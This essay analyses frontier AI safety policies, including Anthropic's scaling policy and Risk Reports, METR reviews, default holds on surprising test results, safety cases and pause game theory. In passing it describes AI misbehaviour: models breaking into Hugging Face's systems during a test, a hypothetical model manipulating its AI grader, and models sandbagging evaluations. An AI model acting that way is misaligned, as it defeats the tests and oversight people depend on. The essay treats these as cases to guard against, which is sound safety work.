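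This can happen without anyone lying. Suppose a company thinks that pausing needlessly would be nine times as bad as missing a real crossing. To minimise its expected losses, it will declare a crossing only when it is more than 90 percent sure. If it thought the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50 percent. A company may weigh the mistakes this way when it decides whether to pause. But when a finding automatically triggers a pause, the downsides of pausing also affect what the company says its model can do.

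Version 2.2 reduced the problem by treating the threshold as crossed when results were inconclusive, so less evidence was needed to trigger a response. It did not remove the pressure, because a company that wants to avoid the response then has a reason to accept a weak demonstration of safety.

Under version 3, Anthropic can say that a model has crossed a threshold without having to stop. Karnofsky expects this to make the Risk Reports more honest, and says he would not have wanted to work on them under the old penalties.

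The events of 2026 only partly support him. In July, Anthropic revised the automated research threshold so that constant or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI. It explained that the threshold was meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, which steady progress does not suggest. In the public version of its August Risk Report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under twofold, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above twofold plausible.

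METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Anthropic had given the public a firmer answer than its own analysis supported, even though no automatic pause was at stake. Crossing the threshold would have had some consequences even under version 3, including compulsory outside review of a heavily redacted report.

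On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models. A day earlier it had said, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the earlier one is about a single model and the later one is about where the company's research is heading.

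The company declared a threshold met based on a forecast, as Karnofsky's argument would lead us to expect once the penalty was gone. But METR had published its doubts five days earlier, and a company selling shares has legal reasons to disclose important facts to investors. Either could have prompted the declaration under the old policy too.

Another way to remove the pressure is for a company to keep the heavy penalty but let someone else decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, much as Koessler and colleagues suggest using outside assessors for risk estimates. Karnofsky's argument is strong against a policy under which the company both makes the finding and bears the penalty, but weaker against penalties in general.

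### Ambitious but achievable goals

Karnofsky also thinks people work harder towards a demanding goal they can reach than towards one they cannot. He says he would run a five-kilometre race faster if he were trying for a personal record than for the world record. Before setting a Roadmap goal, Anthropic asked the people who would do the work whether it was feasible, and considered how it might come to regret the goal.

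Karnofsky's best evidence is the work on jailbreaks, which succeeded because the target was hard but reachable. But that work was done under the old policy, when missing the target could in principle have delayed a model. He credits the public goal more than the threat of delay, so he expects embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews to be incentive enough under the Roadmap. He still calls it very much an open question whether the Roadmap will be as powerful as the old commitments.

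In February 2026 Anthropic set a Roadmap goal of building an internal method that would find at least as many serious jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty combined, which pays outsiders to find them. It was moderately confident of succeeding by 1 January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on 6 October with an automated system, which it compared with bounties run between April and September.

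The goal had a date and a comparison that someone could check, so it was more specific than much of version 2.2. Anthropic itself chose the goal, carried out the comparison and graded the result. Finishing three months early could mean that the approach works well or that the target was too easy, and one goal is not enough to tell which.

Other goals are harder to grade. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic added the goal of producing a policy framework on how fast AI development should proceed. Anyone can see whether the document appears on time, but readers will disagree about whether it is good.

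### Flexibility to do nothing

A company left to use its own judgement could choose to do nothing. Karnofsky raises this objection himself and concedes that nothing in the policy forces a Risk Report or Roadmap to be good. A careless company could copy version 3, publish reports with little substance and still comply with the policy.

He replies that outsiders can compare what companies actually publish. If Anthropic's reports are good, other companies will feel pressure to match them, and he now expects more from this than from competition over the wording of policies. He admits that the pressure depends on how worried the public is, and that a framework has little effect at a company where nobody takes it seriously. He doubts that a stricter text would help there, because such a company would drop the commitment when keeping it began to hurt the company.

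Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, support version 3 for its candor, but the value of that candor depends on whether Anthropic would have kept its old promises. If it would have broken them anyway, it lost little by admitting this. But it gave up a real benefit if the promises would have led to even a short delay, or to more spending on security to avoid one.

Publishing reasons can also affect decisions inside a company. In 2025, Anthropic published a long report on its Level 3 safeguards. Since then, Karnofsky has often heard colleagues considering a change to the filters point out that they would have to explain it in the next update. Version 3.4 extends this to all the safeguards described in a Risk Report, requiring Anthropic to keep to its description or report noteworthy departures from it.

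The reports have included some bad news. As the blog ai.rud.is notes in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its weapons classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, which a company determined to look good could have left out.

Outside reviewers have also disagreed with Anthropic in public. In February, Anthropic argued in its first Risk Report that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. METR (2026) then updated its review to account for planned changes, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

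Their access and independence have varied, however. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, but these terms were weaker than those version 3.4 sets for a compulsory review. METR's evaluators had far more access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore cannot check much of the basis for METR's conclusions, which makes it harder to compare companies as Karnofsky hopes.

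He has reasons for not requiring outside review sooner. Reviewers see highly sensitive information, and a company has little recourse if reviewers treat it unfairly. Impartial reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety and could become major donors to the nonprofits best able to do the work. He still thinks the requirement should ideally apply somewhat earlier than it does.

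In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August edition, Zvi Mowshowitz criticises how the design works in practice. He points out that the Trust could have requested an outside review of the report but had not, and says he would at least request one next time. He finds it odd that Anthropic leaves cyberattacks out of its main threats. He also complains that the company in effect concedes several of his objections in the text and then reaches the same conclusions as before. If he is right, Anthropic can satisfy a duty to publish its reasons without letting those reasons influence its decision. He does welcome the report's attention to both the total risk and the part that Anthropic adds.

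In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he would have preferred fewer redactions, but he accepts them as a condition of METR's access and suggests that Congress ask for the full version. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who compared her colleagues' assessment with Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed its threshold, days before the declaration in the prospectus. She could make that comparison because Anthropic had published a definition of the threshold.

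Anthropic has since gone further than its policy clearly required. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, rejects stopping AI development but argues for slowing it down, and describes steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. These include working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security can keep up. Karnofsky's approach allows such a pause when the company's leaders judge it right. But outside the scenarios that depend on competitors, version 3.4 of the policy gives no condition for starting or ending one, so an outsider cannot use the policy to object if the company resumes too soon.

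## The case for a default response and a fixed procedure

Nobody will foresee every evaluation result, but a developer can still commit in advance to a default response for surprises and to a procedure for ending that response, which sets out who decides, by when and on what evidence. No organisation has argued for this whole position. Economists, trial statisticians and safety engineers have worked out most of its parts, and the guidelines OpenAI published in September 2026 come close to it.

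### Why the last row matters most

A plan can cover every combination of test results without listing them all if its last row is "otherwise, do Z". Any Z makes the plan complete, even "release the model", so Z must also meet two conditions. Staff must be able to do it before they understand what they have found, and it must be tolerable whatever the result turns out to mean. Withholding a release meets the first condition, but it doesn't always help. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test in July 2026, a later release date would not have protected Hugging Face. A default for models under test therefore has to include stopping the test and cutting off the model's network access.

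Someone also has to decide which results belong in the last row. A team that wants to avoid Z can put an unexpected result in one of the named rows instead. For example, it could record a model that cheated on a biology test and still scored badly as "clearly below the threshold". The developer can make this harder by defining the named rows narrowly, so that "clearly below" applies only if the test ran as planned and nobody found anything unexplained in the logs.

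### Two defaults for the same surprise

In a hypothetical case, a model scores below a company's threshold for biological weapons. An evaluator reading the logs notices that the model spent part of the test persuading the AI grader to raise its marks. The company's framework has no threshold for manipulating other AI systems.

If the default is to launch on the planned date unless someone shows danger, the evaluator has a few days to prove that the behavior could lead to severe harm, and the company has no tests in that area. If the evaluator runs out of time, a dangerous model may reach the public.

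The evaluator's failure to prove danger would also be weak evidence of safety. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, explain that a test can show only the minimum a model can do. They cite a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of a set of common software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better method, it exploited 71 percent on the first attempt and all of them after several.

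If the default is to hold the launch until someone shows that the model is safe, the people who want to launch have to explain the behavior. In the meantime, the company loses revenue, users go without a model that may be harmless, and a rival may get ahead. The hold could also last a very long time, because no test can prove that an ability is absent.

Let p be the probability that the surprise points to a real danger, D the harm if the company goes ahead anyway, and H the cost of holding. If a hold prevents the harm, it has the lower expected cost whenever p is greater than H/D. Suppose the hold costs the company $500 million and the harm would be $100 billion, the scale at which Karnofsky thinks tripwires become worthwhile. Holding is then worth it if the probability of real danger is above 0.5 percent.

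A company that expected to bear only a twentieth of the harm would put its own loss at $5 billion, and would hold only if the chance of harm were above 10 percent. It would therefore tend to proceed in many cases where holding would be better for everyone else, which is a reason to settle the default before a launch depends on it.

The calculation has two weaknesses. Nobody knows p for an unforeseen kind of result, and the cost of repeated holds adds up. A large testing program finds odd behavior all the time, most of it trivial. Twenty holds a year at $500 million each would cost $10 billion, and staff would soon learn to stop reporting oddities.

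The first hold should therefore be short and inexpensive, and longer ones should need more justification. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes that an assessor grade them by matching the evidence required to how severe an error would be, whom it would affect, whether anyone could reverse it and what the alternatives were. A company can reverse a week's delay but not the publication of a model's weights. The paper adds that people can sometimes justifiably act without a single confirmed explanation, so the company in the example could hold the model without first working out why it manipulated the grader.

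### A way out of the hold

A hold with no procedure for ending it will last either until the company loses patience or forever. Here is one possible procedure for the last row of a plan, again invented:

| Deadline | What must happen | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | The evaluation lead records the result and holds the release | Anyone on the team may impose the hold |
| Day 3 | The company tells its board and an outside reviewer | The hold extends to use inside the company |
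| Day 14 | The product team argues in writing that the model is safe, and another team replies | The hold continues |
| Day 30 | A panel with no stake in the launch decides and publishes its reasons | The hold continues, and the company stops training more capable models |

The right-hand column lists further defaults, each of which leaves the model at least as restricted as before. If the bottom cell read "the company may release the model", the company could release it by keeping the panel from meeting. As the cell is written, the people who want to launch have the strongest reason to make sure the panel meets.

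This plan is more specific than a promise to use good judgement because an outsider can check whether the company imposed the hold and met the deadlines, even though the plan leaves the panel's decision open.

### Who decides when the text is silent

Economists have studied the same problem in contracts. Suppose a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, then wants another print run that the contract does not mention. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, use this case to explain residual rights of control, the rights to decide whatever a contract has not settled. Here the owner of the printing press holds them. They assume that the parties cannot describe every future decision in advance, so "some implicit or explicit default" must let somebody choose.

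Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), gives an example with higher stakes. A power plant's owner builds next to a coal mine and signs a long-term contract for its coal. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter, and the contract doesn't cover it. The mine's owner can supply high-ash coal and demand a lot of money to switch, because bringing coal from elsewhere would be expensive for the plant. Nobody foresaw the ash problem, but the plant's owner could foresee that some problem outside the contract would arise, and could have bought the mine beforehand to get the right to decide what to do.

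The same reasoning applies to a safety framework. If it doesn't cover an unexpected result, the company that controls the model decides how to respond, which is in effect an unwritten default. A better framework would name the person or body that decides.

The right to decide can also pass to someone else when a stated event occurs. Hart describes contracts between start-ups and venture capitalists in which the investor may gain control of the board if earnings or net worth fall below a set level. Similarly, an AI company could transfer the decision on release from its chief executive to a panel if an evaluation gives an unlisted result. NVIDIA already has a similar rule for a result it has named in advance, requiring an independent committee to approve models at its highest risk level. However, people may disagree about whether a result was unexpected, whereas accountants can verify that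 earnings have fallen.

Other parts of the theory do not apply here. Grossman and Hart assume that both parties can see what has happened and can renegotiate at no cost, so the parties reach an efficient decision whoever has control. Control affects how they divide the gains, and therefore how much each invests beforehand. But most people whom a dangerous model would put at risk have no contract with its developer, do not see the test result, and cannot pay the developer to wait. Who holds the right to decide may therefore determine whether the model is released at all.

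The point about investment does apply to taking control away from developers. A mine manager who needs a new owner's permission to try an idea has less reason to come up with one. In the same way, a developer that loses control whenever it finds something odd has less reason to look. A plan can counter this by listing the tests the developer must run and treating a skipped test as an unlisted result.

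In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole questioned how much the missing descriptions matter. They argued that parties who cannot describe future events may still be able to foresee the possible payoffs and their probabilities. The parties can then write the contract in terms of payoffs and fill in the physical details later, provided the contract gives each of them a reason to report those details truthfully.

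For evaluations, this suggests a last row about consequences, under which the developer holds the model if a result of any kind makes harm above a stated size plausible. That row could cover a model manipulating its grader even if nobody had thought of that possibility. But Maskin and Tirole's solution relies on two informed parties who can contradict each other, and often only the developer has seen the logs. Oliver Hart and John Moore also showed in 1999 that such contracts can lose their value when the parties can't commit not to renegotiate, and a company that can revise its own framework doesn't even need another party's agreement to do so.

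Lawmakers face a related choice between rules and standards, which Louis Kaplow illustrates in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) with a ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour and a ban on driving at an excessive speed. Lawmakers decide what the rule forbids before anyone drives, while a court decides afterwards what counts as excessive under the standard. A rule takes more work to write but less to apply, so it saves work overall when the same situation comes up often. Suppose a company needs 200 days of staff time to write a good rule, and each case then takes 1 day instead of the 21 it would take under a standard. The rule saves 20 days per case, so it makes up for the time spent writing it by the tenth case.

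By this reasoning, a developer should write rules for familiar results, such as biology scores, and leave rare ones to a standard. But courts usually apply standards after the act, which would be too late to prevent a catastrophe. A default response avoids this problem by setting a rule for the immediate action, which is to hold, and a standard for ending the hold, such as a convincing argument that the model is safe. Someone independent still has to apply that standard, as a court would.

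### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers have combined preset rules with human judgement for decades. Drug trials often include an interim look at the data so that researchers can stop early if the drug clearly works. But if they apply the usual 5 percent test both halfway through and at the end, a drug that does nothing has about an 8.3 percent chance of passing at least once, rather than 5 percent.

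In 1979 Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a design that avoids this by requiring very strong evidence early on. It measures evidence by z, the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error. With one look halfway and one at the end, the trial stops early only if z is beyond 2.797, and z must be beyond 1.977 at the end to count as a positive result. The chance of a false positive over both looks is 5 percent, the same as for a single test with a threshold of 1.96.

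Suppose a trial has 400 patients, half of whom take the drug. At the halfway point, 30 of 100 patients on the placebo have died, against 17 of 100 on the drug. The difference is 0.13 and its standard error is about 0.060, so z is about 2.17. That would pass an ordinary test, but it is below the 2.797 needed to stop early, so the trial continues. By the end, 60 of 200 patients on the placebo have died, against 42 of 200 on the drug. z is then about 2.06, and the researchers can report a benefit.

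An independent monitoring board usually sees the interim figures, while the drug's maker does not. The board may depart from the boundary by letting a trial run on after a crossing to learn more about side effects, or by recommending a stop when no boundary has been reached because patients are suffering unexpected harm. Neither departure raises the chance of wrongly announcing a benefit, but stopping to announce a benefit before z reaches the boundary does.

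A response plan can set similarly unequal standards for departing from it. Decision-makers could hold back a model that the plan would release whenever they judged it best, but they would need much stronger grounds and outside agreement to release a model that the plan would hold back.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial shows why a board should look beyond the expected results. Its planners specified a one-sided test because they expected the drugs to help or at worst do nothing. The board also monitored for harm, using an advisory boundary. In 1989 the researchers stopped giving patients two of the drugs after 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died, compared with 22 of the 725 taking the placebo.

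AI developers cannot copy the mathematics of drug trials. Random assignment lets statisticians calculate how the test statistic z would behave if a drug did nothing. Capability tests have no equivalent, so a threshold on a test score has no known error rate. A trial also counts the same outcome throughout, while developers replace their tests as models improve. Developers can more easily copy the division of roles. A company could set the boundary in advance and give unexpected results to people who do not gain from the launch.

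### Arguing that a model is safe

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic had to apply stronger safeguards unless it could argue that a model was far enough below a threshold. That default applied only to capabilities for which the policy set a threshold.

A safety case can cover more. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an organised, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to release in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that governments consider using safety cases to check whether companies comply with future regulation.

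When a developer may go ahead only with an accepted safety case, the plan does not need a separate entry for every possible result. If an unlisted result appears, the reviewers ask whether the safety argument still holds. In the invented example, that argument relies on the model's test scores, and the scores rely on a grader that the model has just manipulated. The argument therefore fails until someone repairs it, even though nobody had listed grader manipulation as a possible result.

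A safety case can still miss things, depending on what it covers. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) writes that safety engineers usually begin by drawing a boundary around the system. A boundary that is too small leaves out some of the risks they are responsible for, and one that is too large makes them answer for things they cannot control. A safety case for OpenAI's released products, for example, would not have covered models that escaped from an internal test. Engineers also usually focus on harm from a system's intended use, which leaves out people who want to make weapons with it.

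Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, would have developers write down what their tests take for granted. They list three assumptions behind tests of an existing model:

- the evaluators have thought of every relevant way the model could cause harm;
- a model that fails the test tasks would also fail the dangerous ones;
- the evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities.

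Seven more assumptions concern future models, including that warning signs will appear well before the dangerous abilities do. Developers would justify the assumptions to outside experts and publish them unless publication would be dangerous. Regulators could stop development if the tests showed an unacceptable danger, or if the developer failed to list its assumptions or justify them adequately.

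Under this rule, the developer needs more than clean results to proceed. The manipulated grader would be evidence against the assumption that the test tasks are a good measure, and the developer would have to defend that assumption again or stop.

The rule is very strict, because Barnett and Thiergart think that nobody can currently justify many of the assumptions. They consider some of the assumptions defensible for misuse by people, at least in principle. For models acting on their own, they do not see how evaluators could justify claiming to have drawn out everything a model can do, since a model might deliberately do badly. If regulators applied the rule literally, they would have to halt work on the most capable models now. People who support such a halt will welcome that result, but a company that wants a workable default needs a standard of evidence that somebody can meet.

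### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI paused frontier training in 2026, as Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). About six weeks later, on 28 September, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines that combine a default with a procedure. OpenAI argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behavior. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

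卜's article *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese business news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The documentation has to cover how the company trains the model to behave well, how it contains the model and how it monitors it. A member of another team then writes a dissent report, identifying flaws in the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

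Two further provisions deal with surprises. Each high-priority safety alert has a time limit, and the training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges the alert in time. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing all affected runs at once if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case, whether or not anyone listed that problem beforehand.

The veto favors caution, like a monitoring board's freedom to stop a trial, because one reviewer can stop a run but none can approve one alone. Because the pause is automatic, inattention also leads to a halt. However, reviewers and training staff all work for OpenAI, and a chief scientist may want a model as much as the team building it. 卜 reports that auditors should get enough access to verify the argument and that internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, should be able to see it, but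 those auditors and bodies do not appear among the people with a veto. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them and expected to change them, so they show what such a procedure can contain but are weak evidence that a company will follow one.

### If nobody can show safety

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticizes the standard for ending a hold. Under the scheme he considers, a company must halt development unless it convinces outside auditors that its model will not cause harm or escape control. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous. In his view, auditors would have to rely on judgements with no principled basis, under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and companies would carry on as before with the auditors' approval.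 He also sees a smaller risk that the scheme would hold models for too long.

The two risks come from the same uncertainty about what counts as showing safety, under which demanding auditors would hold every model and lenient ones would hold none. A procedure cannot resolve that uncertainty, but if it requires a company to publish its assumptions, a dissent report and the panel's reasons, outsiders can tell when a weak argument has passed. The default is also more useful for some dangers than for others. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators could probably outdo amateur attackers at finding what a model can be made to do, particularly if the evaluators can retrain the model and the attackers cannot. A company could therefore end a hold over amateur misuse on reasonable evidence long before it could end one over a model that might be hiding its abilities.

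Westover also objects to waiting for a dangerous model before slowing down. He compares this to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. Thieves could steal a company's research methods before it has built anything too dangerous to release, and no test result would trigger a hold. Any response plan has this limit, because it applies only when there is a result to respond to. He would prefer immediate limits on the use of AI in AI research. A developer could adopt those limits and still need a default response to unexpected test results.

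### Rewriting the tests

In 2024, METR raised a different difficulty with the core of this position. Because early tests are rough, METR expected that the right response to reaching a threshold, and the right thing to promise in advance, would often be to pause and build better tests. This could be wiser than paying for expensive safeguards against a risk that might not exist. But METR warned that rewriting a test after a model has crossed the threshold could destroy the accountability that the commitment was meant to create, because developers would have intense pressure and plenty of opportunity to build a new test that produced the result they wanted.

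A default response makes this more pressing, since a company will often end a hold by using a new test. The best answer is to set the rules for changing tests before any model nears a threshold. The rules should keep the hold in place while the new test is being built, and require outside reviewers to approve the tasks, the pass mark and the amount of elicitation before anyone runs the test on the model in question. They should also require the company to publish the old result next to the new one and explain why they differ. METR asked for rigorous scrutiny by independent experts and, where possible, the public. Anthropic's current policy requires outside review in some circumstances, though not specifically when the company changes a test.

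The number of attempts needs a limit too, just as a trial needs stricter boundaries when researchers look at the data twice. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20 percent chance of passing any one replacement test because of flaws in the test. If the company can try three tests with unrelated flaws and rely on whichever the model passes, the chance of a wrong all-clear is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. To keep it at 20 percent over three attempts, each test would have to pass a dangerous model no more than about 7 percent of the time. METR applied the same logic to repeated runs of a single test. Evaluators with an inconclusive score could run the test again, but had to correct for stopping once they got a favorable result, or else treat the model as above the threshold.

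Reviewers can also try a new test on someone or something known to have the ability, such as a human expert or an earlier model. If the expert or earlier model fails, the test would miss the ability in the new model too, so a low score should not end the hold. This check works for familiar dangers, such as help with laboratory work. For a danger that nobody has seen before, reviewers have no known case to try and have to judge the developer's argument without this check.

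## The case for fixing responses jointly or by law

A developer that fixes its responses, publishes its reasons or adopts a default can still rewrite its own promise. Some critics argue that this lets it escape the promise however it is worded, and that even a company that keeps its promise may achieve little if its rivals carry on. They want several developers to commit together or a government to impose the commitment, much as Anterola and colleagues propose with their common minimum.

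### Promises that their authors can rewrite

Oliver Habryka, who runs a widely read forum on AI safety, argued over this with Karnofsky and others after Anthropic, in February 2026, dropped its promise to hold models back. He recalled Anthropic employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had his sailors bind him before they passed the Sirens, with orders not to release him however much he begged. But Anthropic could change its own policy, and Habryka's view is that a company hasn't committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. He thought a pause depended on whether Anthropic's leaders considered it a good idea, because they would rewrite the policy if they didn't.

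A defender of the old policy answered that its text had made very clear when Anthropic would pause, and that the chance of a later change was a separate complaint. This is a fair defense of the policy's specificity, but Habryka's complaint was that the policy did not bind Anthropic. Karnofsky replied that he had never expected only the details to change, since new kinds of projects often end up almost unrecognisable. He said that he had always hoped if-then commitments would lead to regulation, and that he had written about escape clauses from early on. Another critic had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned, not to remove the promise to pause, and said that people had made career decisions based on that promise.

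Habryka is right that a promise does not strictly bind a company that can revise it. The promise can still affect what the company does, because revising it would do the company some harm. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a rewrite would cost a company $300 million in lost trust and departing staff. The company would keep a promise that required a two-week delay costing $100 million, but would rewrite one that required a year's delay costing several billion. Companies therefore tend to keep such promises when doing so is inexpensive. Anthropic's rewrite fits this pattern, since the company kept the weapons filters it already ran and dropped the commitment to an open-ended delay.

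### Pausing alone

The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a different reason for the change. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whether or not other developers did the same. But the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer stops while others go on without strong safeguards, it can no longer do safety research on the most capable models, and the world may end up less safe. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

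Whether a pause by one developer backfires depends on how much it changes what rivals do. Suppose a careful developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year and a careless rival has a 5 percent chance. If the two chances are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 5.95 percent. A pause by the careful developer lowers it to 5 percent, provided the rival behaves as before. If the rival instead takes over the careful developer's customers and researchers, and speeds up so much that its own chance rises above 5.95 percent, the pause has increased the overall risk.

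If both developers start at a 3 percent risk, their combined risk is about 5.9 percent. A pause by one would increase that total only if the other's risk almost doubled. The argument against pausing alone is therefore strongest for a company that is much safer than its competitors, and every company has reasons to believe that it is.

A pause by a leading developer can also slow its rivals. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out that Chinese companies train on the outputs of American models and can steal American methods, so slower progress in the United States would give them less to copy. They are writing about a nationwide slowdown. If only one American company paused, followers could still copy the others.

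### A game with two developers

A simple game shows what a promise about rivals can and cannot do. Developers A and B each choose whether to pause or proceed. The payoffs below, with A's listed first, reflect everything each developer cares about, including profit and safety.

| | B pauses | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A proceeds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

B does better by proceeding, whatever A does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if A pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if A proceeds. A is in the same position, so both proceed and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both paused.

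Suppose A now pledges to pause if B verifiably pauses, and to proceed otherwise. B can no longer get ahead while A waits. It gets 3 if both pause and 1 if both proceed, so it pauses. As long as A can reliably see what B is doing, A risks nothing by making the pledge, because the worst it can get is the 1 it would have had anyway.

The pledge works only if A has to keep it. Once B has paused, A could get 4 by proceeding instead of 3 by pausing. If A can rewrite its policy at that point, B will expect it to and will proceed, because B gets 1 by proceeding and 0 by pausing alone. So Habryka's objection also applies to conditional promises, and a company that offers to pause if others do still needs some way to make that offer binding.

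Verification doesn't have to be perfect. Let m be the chance that A mistakes B's secret work for a pause, and f the chance that A fails to recognise a real pause. B then expects 3(1 − f) from pausing and 1 + 3m from proceeding, so pausing is better for B only if f + m is less than two-thirds. This margin is generous but depends on the payoffs chosen here. If B got 10 by proceeding alone, and m and f were equal, pausing would be better for B only if each were below one-sixth.

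If both developers make the same pledge, each may wait for the other to start. They can agree on a date, or one can go first. Westover thinks this problem is a reason to slow down now. He doubts a company's promise to stop once things become dangerous, and worries that a pause with no set date would surprise others and leave too little time to negotiate. A company that accepts a real loss today gives its rivals better evidence that it is serious.

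All this assumes that B would like both companies to pause, but B might not. A company in second place may fear that a pause would keep it there, or its leaders may think the danger is slight. Suppose B gets 3 if both proceed and only 1 if both pause, with its other payoffs unchanged. Given A's pledge, B does better by proceeding, so A's condition is never met and A proceeds too. Better verification would not help, because it would only confirm that B had not paused.

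A government can change B's choice by imposing a penalty worth F for proceeding. B then gets 3 − F by proceeding against A's pledge and 1 by pausing, so any penalty above 2 is enough to make B pause. Without the pledge, the penalty would have to be above 3, because B might hope to get ahead while A paused. A conditional promise by one developer therefore makes a law easier to enforce on another. But the government has to be able to impose the penalty on B, which is hard if B is in another country.

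### Clauses about competitors

Safety frameworks have dealt with rivals in two opposite ways. An escape clause lets a company drop a commitment already in force because of a competitor's behavior, while a competitor-contingent commitment binds the company only if competitors meet some condition.

METR's 2023 proposal belongs to the first kind. A company that used the clause would have to admit that its own work was no longer safe, and the embarrassment discourages casual use. However, the company decides whether its rivals are dangerous enough and whether it has run out of other ways to stop them. METR also set no minimum for the safeguards the company would keep. Karnofsky's 2024 primer offered looser wording, under which a company might stop following its commitments once someone who did not follow them was close to building a more capable model. A company could use that version even if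 the rival was careful and had only declined to sign.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a narrower clause. It lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

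An outsider can check much of this, since a release is public. The minimum is weak, though, because it depends on the rival's safeguards. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI could weaken its own a great deal and still have the stronger ones. The test of overall risk has a similar problem. The more a rival's unprotected model already helps people who want to do harm, the less difference another one makes. If several companies reasoned this way in turn, each could truthfully say that it had added little.

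Anthropic's current policy takes the opposite approach in an appendix on competitors. If the company has developed, or is about to develop, a model past its automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon, it promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and release as needed. It also promises to follow its industry-wide recommendations where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so, which is close to A's pledge in the game.

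"I pause unless you proceed" and "I pause if you pause" would be equivalent if each developer could see exactly what the other was doing, but they differ when a company can't tell. Under OpenAI's clause, the requirements stay in place until OpenAI confirms that a rival has proceeded. Under Anthropic's, the firm duty to delay begins only once the evidence about competitors is good enough. Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement.

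Competitors rarely publish how close they are to a capability, so the lack of evidence will usually leave Anthropic free to choose. Anthropic declared in November 2026 that its automated research threshold had been met, so the evidence about competitors may now decide whether the first scenario applies. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but that describes an attitude, which nobody can check.

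Developers could reduce this uncertainty by showing each other and the public what precautions they take, and Anthropic offers its commitments partly to encourage that. A joint agreement would also state what counts as proof. Such an agreement might need a government's approval, because competitors who agree to hold back products can break competition law.

### What the law now requires

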